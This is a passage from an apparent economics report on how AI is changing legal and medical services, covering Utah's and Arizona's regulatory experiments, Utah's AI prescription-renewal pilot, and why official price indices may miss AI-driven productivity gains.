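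Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, replied that she had seen no data showing that these firms harm clients more often than others do. The available figures cannot settle the question. IAALS's *Alternative Business Structures in the U.S.* mentions 24 disciplinary charges connected with the new firms, which led to two complaints against firms and two against their compliance lawyers. Arizona as a whole had 2,797 charges in 2023 for 25,820 lawyers, about 11 for every 100. Comparing the new firms with that rate would require knowing how many lawyers they employ, and a firm may have one or fifty.

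There is even less evidence on what clients paid. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2026) estimates that the sandbox produced $1.17–1.71 of social value for every dollar invested in its first three years. It assumes that about 80% of users would otherwise have handled the matter themselves. If so, the sandbox mostly brought legal help to people who would not have hired a lawyer, and only about one user in five could have saved on a lawyer's bill. Suppose 100 people use a new $400 service, and 20 of them would otherwise have paid a lawyer $1,500. Those 20 save $1,100 each, but total spending rises from $30,000 to $40,000.

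Arizona's growth is also weak evidence about prices, because many of the new firms handle personal injury claims and mass lawsuits over harmful products. These firms usually charge a share of the settlement and compete for clients through advertising. If a firm with outside investors and AI cut its cost on a $60,000 settlement by $4,000, it could spend the savings on advertising and still take a third of the settlement, leaving the client with the same $40,000.

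Arizona began its alternative business structure (ABS) program partly to reduce consumers' legal costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026). The Arizona Supreme Court's *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration Section § 7-209* (2026) now requires that a licence at least partly benefit people in the state and that the firm's lawyers do some legal work.

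Other states are keeping such firms out. Since January 2026, California has barred its lawyers from sharing fees with them, with narrow exceptions. Illinois passed a similar ban in 2026, according to Law360's *Ill. Gov. Signs Bill Restricting PE Role In Legal Industry*. Tennessee's highest court kept its ownership rule in October but left room to reconsider it, as Akers reports in *Tennessee Supreme Court denies private equity ownership of law firms*. Minnesota law professors Edward Adams and John Matheson argue against such restrictions in an article summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Adams & Matheson on Nonlawyer Ownership of Law Firms* (2026). They think nonlawyer owners and waivers for people without a licence could close much or all of the gap in legal help for people on low and middle incomes, and would force existing firms to compete.

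### Diagnosis and prescriptions

In medicine, AI may already diagnose some cases better than the doctor a patient would otherwise see. Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes how the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

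Real patients may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or dismiss pain, which simulated patients do not do. Someone using a chatbot at home also cannot order a scan or a biopsy, so there is less information to work from than in the test. The result is strong evidence that AI can reason well from good information, but weaker evidence about what people learn by describing their own illness.

Even a correct answer saves the patient money only if she can act on it on her own. A woman who learns that her rash is harmless skips a $90 visit, but if she learns that she needs a prescription drug, she still has to pay for the visit.

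Utah has begun to relax that rule for repeat prescriptions. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the country's first program to let AI take part legally in decisions about renewals. Doctronic's software can renew about 190 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically forbid this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

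In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, human supervision decreases in stages. Doctors review the first 250 patients, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) in JAMA Health Forum. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will then check 10% of cases, and later a random sample.

The same article gives the results of the first five months. The software recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with about 66, and that doctor or a second one approved all but about two. The software passed the other 28 requests to a doctor, and the reviewers thought it had been too cautious in about nine of them. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has started its own review. Two doubtful renewals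 in 72 may be no worse than what busy doctors do, but the pilot did not check doctors' own renewals the same way.

*Utah Becomes First State to Pilot AI for Prescription Renewals* (2026), a post on a small technology site, reports a price of $4 per renewal. If a doctor's review takes three minutes and costs $2 a minute, reviewing every renewal costs $6 each, more than the price. Reviewing one in ten costs an average of 60 cents per renewal. At those costs, the $4 price can last only if the state lets the company stop having doctors review most renewals. A patient whose doctor required a $90 visit for each renewal would save $86, while one whose doctor renewed prescriptions after a phone call might save only time.

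In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact and called for the program's immediate suspension. Eleven of its 14 members signed (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state kept the program going and set up a joint working group with the board. By October, three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, had pilots in Utah, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

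Utah has therefore expanded AI prescribing while shrinking its legal sandbox. One difference is that the state's supreme court controls the legal sandbox, while a commerce department office that helps companies try out AI made the agreement with Doctronic. Lawyers had petitioned the court to limit the sandbox, and the office did not ask the medical board before making the agreement.

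## What do professional prices show about how far AI is changing the economy?

When a patient in Utah renews a prescription for $4 instead of paying for a $90 visit, official statistics will probably not count the saving. The price of a visit has not changed and doctors have sold one fewer visit, so the statistics show steady medical prices and lower medical output.

Statisticians use a price index to calculate a profession's real output, so errors in the index lead to errors in their productivity figures. This matters to anyone looking for signs of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

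### What the official indices follow

The US government's two main families of price indices are the Consumer Price Index, which measures what households pay, and the Producer Price Index, which measures what sellers receive. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, economists mainly use producer prices to convert revenue into real output, and consumer prices to adjust incomes for the cost of living.

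To build a producer price index, a field economist from the bureau visits a firm and narrows down what it sells to one particular service for one particular buyer. The firm then reports the price of that service, usually every month, until the bureau draws a new sample seven or eight years later. This method is harder to apply to a law firm than to a maker of steel bolts, because a law firm seldom handles the same matter twice.

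In medicine, the price indices track what insurers pay. Slides from the Bureau of Labor Statistics define the price as the reimbursement the doctor receives from all payers, not the amount billed. The unit priced is a visit or treatment at a doctor's office and a stay for a hospital inpatient. The consumer index normally tracks what buyers pay out of pocket, but for doctors it too uses the price the physician receives. According to the Bureau, households' own spending, including their share of premiums, determines the weight of medical care in the overall index, while the price changes include payments by private insurers and Medicare.

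The methods for measuring prices in law and accounting are harder to determine. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index Factsheets* include one for medical care but none for legal or accounting services. A law firm that has to price last year's matter again can multiply the old hours by this year's rate, which amounts to reporting an hourly rate, or it can apply this year's rate to a new estimate of the hours the matter would take now.

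The official figures for legal prices look more like hourly rates than prices for a standard matter. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index*, legal prices were 7.7% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Thomson Reuters found that hourly rates at the firms it tracks rose 7.0% over the same period. The index rose 6.5% between December and March, when many firms reset their rates. By contrast, the Bureau's *Producer Price Index by Industry* shows almost no change at lawyers' offices between June and October. Firms may renegotiate fixed fees in the new year too, so the timing is only suggestive. But if many firms had been reporting that AI cut the hours on a standard matter, the index should have risen clearly less than their rates.

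After budget cuts and staff losses, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has not collected enough prices in recent years to publish the consumer price index for legal services consistently. When the index jumped by more than 11% one January, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP, used the producer price index for that month instead.

Since the mid-1990s, the three professions' producer prices have moved very differently.

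| Service | Starting point | Reading in 2026 | Average rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' offices | 100 in December 1996 | 339.0 in October | 4.2% |
| Financial audits | 100 in June 1995 | 188.8 in May | 2.1% |
| Doctors' offices | 100 in December 1996 | 150.9 in August | 1.4% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics price index for doctors' offices moved by less than 0.1% between April and August 2026, while insurers were complaining that AI had raised their bills. Both can be true if the index follows the price of each level of visit separately, as the bureau's method of narrowing down to a specific service suggests. In the earlier example, a scribe moves ten of a doctor's 100 visits from level 3 to level 4, and her income from all 100 rises from $11,000 to $11,400. The index wouldn't move, and statisticians would record 3.6% more medical care from the same doctor. If the insurers are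 right that the patients got the same care as before, the statisticians would be counting a price increase as a gain in productivity.

The audit index also stayed roughly level, falling about 0.3% between January and May 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Companies' average audit fees rose 7% in the 2025 fiscal year. The two figures cover different periods, and a company whose audit grows pays more even if the price of a fixed audit stays the same. The Bureau's *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* would be a better guide to prices across accounting firms, but its accounting series on the St. Louis Fed's website ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

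### One matter, measured twice

AI can appear to have an effect or not, depending on whether a price index tracks hourly rates or the price of a whole matter. Suppose a firm handles a matter in ten hours at $400 an hour, then uses AI to do it in five and doubles its rate. The client pays $4,000 both times. The table shows the value of each kind of index in this example, with the pre-AI level set at 100.

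| What the firm does | Client's bill | With an index of hourly rates | With an index of whole matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours at $400, before AI | $4,000 | Price 100, output 100, productivity 100 | Price 100, output 100, productivity 100 |
| Five hours at $800 | $4,000 | Price 200, output 50, productivity 100 | Price 100, output 100, productivity 200 |
| Five hours at $400 | $2,000 | Price 100, output 50, productivity 100 | Price 50, output 100, productivity 200 |
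| Ten hours at $400, with more research | $4,000 | Price 100, output 100, productivity 100 | Price 100, output 100, productivity 100 |

With an index of hourly rates, productivity is 100 in every row, and the arithmetic guarantees it. Revenue is the rate times the hours, so

real output = (rate × hours) ÷ rate = hours.

Output per billed hour then cannot change, however good the software gets. An index of whole matters shows the doubling in both cases where the firm saves time. Neither index shows any benefit from the extra research in the last row, because neither measures the quality of the work.

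This kind of error distorts the figures for law much more than those for the whole economy, because most legal services revenue comes from businesses (about 71% in 2012). Suppose a manufacturer pays $4,000 for the matter that now takes five hours, and statisticians conclude that it bought half as much legal work as before. The law firm's productivity then looks too low, but the manufacturer's looks too high because it seems to have made the same goods with fewer inputs. The two errors cancel out in GDP.

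Errors in measuring professional prices do not cancel out in GDP when the buyer is a household or a government. If those buyers' legal bills made up 0.5% of national spending, failing to measure a 25% productivity gain would understate GDP by about 0.1%, a one-time error. Health care is nearly a fifth of American spending and most of it goes to patients, so errors in medical prices can distort GDP far more.

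### Why steady prices settle so little

Legal prices could stay steady because AI has saved lawyers almost no time, or because it has saved them a lot of time and firms have kept the savings or used the hours for more research. Falling prices are harder to explain without a real saving, because few firms can keep charging less if their costs have not fallen.

Suppose an economist thinks it equally likely that AI has cut the cost of legal work a lot or hardly at all. She knows that licences and fixed fees can keep prices up, so she thinks there is a 70% chance that prices won't have fallen even if costs have fallen a lot. If costs have hardly fallen, she puts that chance at 95%. If she then learns that prices haven't fallen, her probability that costs have fallen a lot drops only from 50% to 42%. If she learns that prices have fallen, it rises from 50% to 86%.

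Even when prices fall, the cause can be weaker demand rather than AI. American legal prices rose by an average of 4.6% a year from 2002 to 2008 and by 3.0% a year over the following decade. After the financial crisis, corporate clients cut their legal budgets, demanded discounts and sent routine work to cheaper suppliers. Software that sorted documents also contributed to the slowdown.

Because of the Baumol effect, professional prices can even rise when AI transforms other parts of the economy. The 7% increase in lawyers' rates is weak evidence of such a transformation too, since demand for their work was strong and rates were already climbing before most lawyers used AI.

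### Capability, use and results

Some researchers conclude that AI's impact should be judged by how people use it and what results they get, rather than by what it can do in tests. Curl and colleagues, two of whom call this approach "AI as normal technology", apply it to law. They argue that better models have not yet produced more reliable legal products because firms need time to change how they work and train people to use the tools.

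*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) provides experimental support for separating AI's capability from its use. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. They worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. Each participant received $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if expert graders gave it at least five out of seven.

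Workers with AI earned $1.79 a minute, compared with $0.73 for those without it, and a little over half of that gain came from speed. Each additional year of progress in the models cut the time for a task by 8%. Models trained with more computing power produced better work on their own, but people working with newer models did not produce better work than people working with older ones. Merali suggests that people stopped improving their work once it was good enough.

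The gains also depended on the task, with AI adding $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing but only $0.34 on tasks that required several steps with other software. The participants used an ordinary chatbot with limited access to tools, and today's agents would probably do much better on the multi-step tasks. Agents can also work without a person who accepts a merely adequate result. In a licensed profession, though, the law still requires a person to review and sign the result, so the limit that Merali found in people's habits may persist there.

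Results arrive late, which is a good reason not to rely on them alone. Medicare's efficiency adjustment comes every three years, and many companies keep the same auditor for more than a decade, so someone who ignored AI until those prices moved would be among the last to notice it. AI's capabilities give an earlier warning of economic change, though its use and results are a better measure of what has already happened. People who disagree about AI's economic importance often disagree less about what it can do now than about how long its effects will take to appear.

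### From task savings to economic growth

One way to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy is to multiply the average cost saving on the affected tasks by those tasks' share of all costs. If AI cuts costs by 30% on tasks that make up 5% of the total, the economy can produce about 1.5% more with the same resources. The economist Daron Acemoglu used this kind of approach and estimated a modest near-term effect. According to Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, he also warned that a cost saving is not the same as a gain in welfare.

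Merali put his experimental results into Acemoglu's framework and estimated that continued progress in AI could raise American productivity by about 20% over a decade, or 1.8% a year. His estimate is higher than earlier ones mainly because he assumes that the models will keep improving. He also assumes that they will stay cheap to run. The participants in his experiments did not risk losing a licence or being sued by a client. If a quarter of the economy were so tightly regulated that it gained nothing, the same calculation would give 15%.

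The method treats a saved hour in law like a saved hour anywhere else, so it assumes that lawyers or their clients put the time to productive use. If both sides of a lawsuit spend their saved hours on more motions, those hours still count as savings even though nobody is better off. The simple version also assumes that prices reflect costs, which is doubtful where licence holders earn rents.

Once AI's gains become large, Baumol's effect limits how much further gains can add to the economy. Suppose professional services take $10 of every $100 that a country spends, and people buy the same amount of them whatever they cost. If AI halves their cost, the country saves $5. Halving it again saves $2.50, and each further halving saves less. Even if professional services became free, the country would pay $90 for what used to cost $100, so it could produce at most 11% more. The gain would be larger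 if people who now go without a lawyer or a doctor began to use one.

Now suppose instead that productivity grows by 5% a year in the rest of the economy and by 1% in the professions, and that people keep buying the output of both in the same proportions.

| Years from now | Professions' share of spending | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 19% | 4.2% |
| 50 | 44% | 3.3% |

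Growth slows because the country spends more and more of its income on the slow sector, even though nothing has gone wrong in the fast one. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this kind of bottleneck into a model of AI and growth published in 2019. As Ruan summarizes it, AI automates the production of both goods and ideas, and its effect on growth depends on how easily the economy can replace what AI does badly with what it does well. Regulation needs no special treatment in the model, because a task that the law reserves for a person slows growth in the same way as a task no machine can do.

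Bottlenecks vary in strength across later work. Ruan describes a 2026 paper by Charles Jones that compares explosive growth with growth limited by bottlenecks, and one by Davidson on the demanding conditions under which automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. AI research needs no licence, so professional rules would do little to slow its automation directly. They could still delay the use of its results, for example if patients need a doctor's appointment to get a new treatment.

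The Baumol effect was small in Bastani and colleagues' model of European public services, but the model included only modest automation. The professions matter more in a model where productivity rises a lot in the rest of the economy.

Early productivity figures can also understate AI's effect. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in 2021 that a new general-purpose technology first requires large investments in training and reorganization, which statisticians mostly don't count as output. Measured productivity therefore looks too low at first and recovers later, in a J-shaped curve. A lawyer who works 1,700 hours a year and spends 50 of them learning to use AI loses about 3% of her output that year.

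### Better signs than the price

Several measures together can distinguish explanations that price alone cannot. The table shows what each would mean for a law firm whose hourly staff can take on other matters.

| What happened to AI's saving | Bill per matter | Hours per matter | Firm's margin | Clients served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI saved very little | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| The firm kept it | Steady | Falls | Rises | Steady or up |
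| Lawyers used it for extra work | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| Clients received it | Falls | Falls | Steady | Rises |

The hours spent on each completed legal matter would be the most informative figure, and firms already have it in their billing records. Banks that press their lawyers to explain AI savings could collect this figure from many firms. Profit margins are easier to find but harder to interpret. Profits at large American firms grew by 13% in 2025, which is consistent with firms keeping the savings from AI, but profits would also have grown if rates and demand had risen without AI.

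All four columns look the same whether AI saves little or leads to extra work. Telling these apart requires examining the work itself, such as the length of contracts or the number of motions, and whether clients do any better. Court data could provide one test without anyone disclosing a bill. Curl and colleagues report that American debt collection suits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and most defendants never respond. If free AI advice is helping people who can't afford lawyers, the share who respond should rise, and so should the share of weak claims that fail.

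In medicine, the result can change a great deal while the official unit of output stays the same. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI needed 57% fewer readings for each cancer they found. An index that tracks the price of a mammogram would show no change if the insurer kept paying the same amount. Survival would be a better measure than cancers found, but it takes years to observe and depends on many things besides the scan.

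Ruan argues more broadly that advanced AI may weaken the link between human benefit and both prices and output. An abundant digital service can be very useful yet nearly free, and a monopolist can charge a lot for something harmful. Ruan would keep prices, profits and GDP as partial signals and judge AI by its lasting effect on people's ability to live well. This is a conceptual framework with no agreed formula, so it cannot yet replace the official figures. But it does apply to the patient in Utah and to anyone who now gets from a chatbot help that a lawyer used to charge $1,500 for.

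### Productivity and pay in late 2026

National productivity figures do not yet show a break with the past. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

That number could easily include a moderate effect of AI. In the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the share of work hours that people said AI saved them grew by 0.8 percentage points in a year and a half. Turning all of that time into extra output would have added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Productivity growth often varies by more than that for other reasons, and nobody knows what it would have been without AI. The number is evidence against AI already transforming the whole economy, because the possible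 errors in legal and audit prices are too small to hide such a change, but it is a poor guide to the next few years.

Labour's share of income has changed more clearly. Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times, which reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Models in which AI takes over workers' tasks predict such a fall, but higher profits unrelated to AI would also cause one, and the national ratio alone cannot show which did.

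Labour's share of income is also hard to interpret in the professions, because partners in law and accounting firms take their income mostly as a share of profit, which national accounts do not count as employee pay. Suppose a law firm pays its employees $6 million and its partners $4 million. If AI lets the partners do without $1 million of junior lawyers' work and keep the money, employees' share of the firm's income falls from 60% to 50%. In the statistics, income would appear to move away from labour, although all of it still goes to people who work at the firm.
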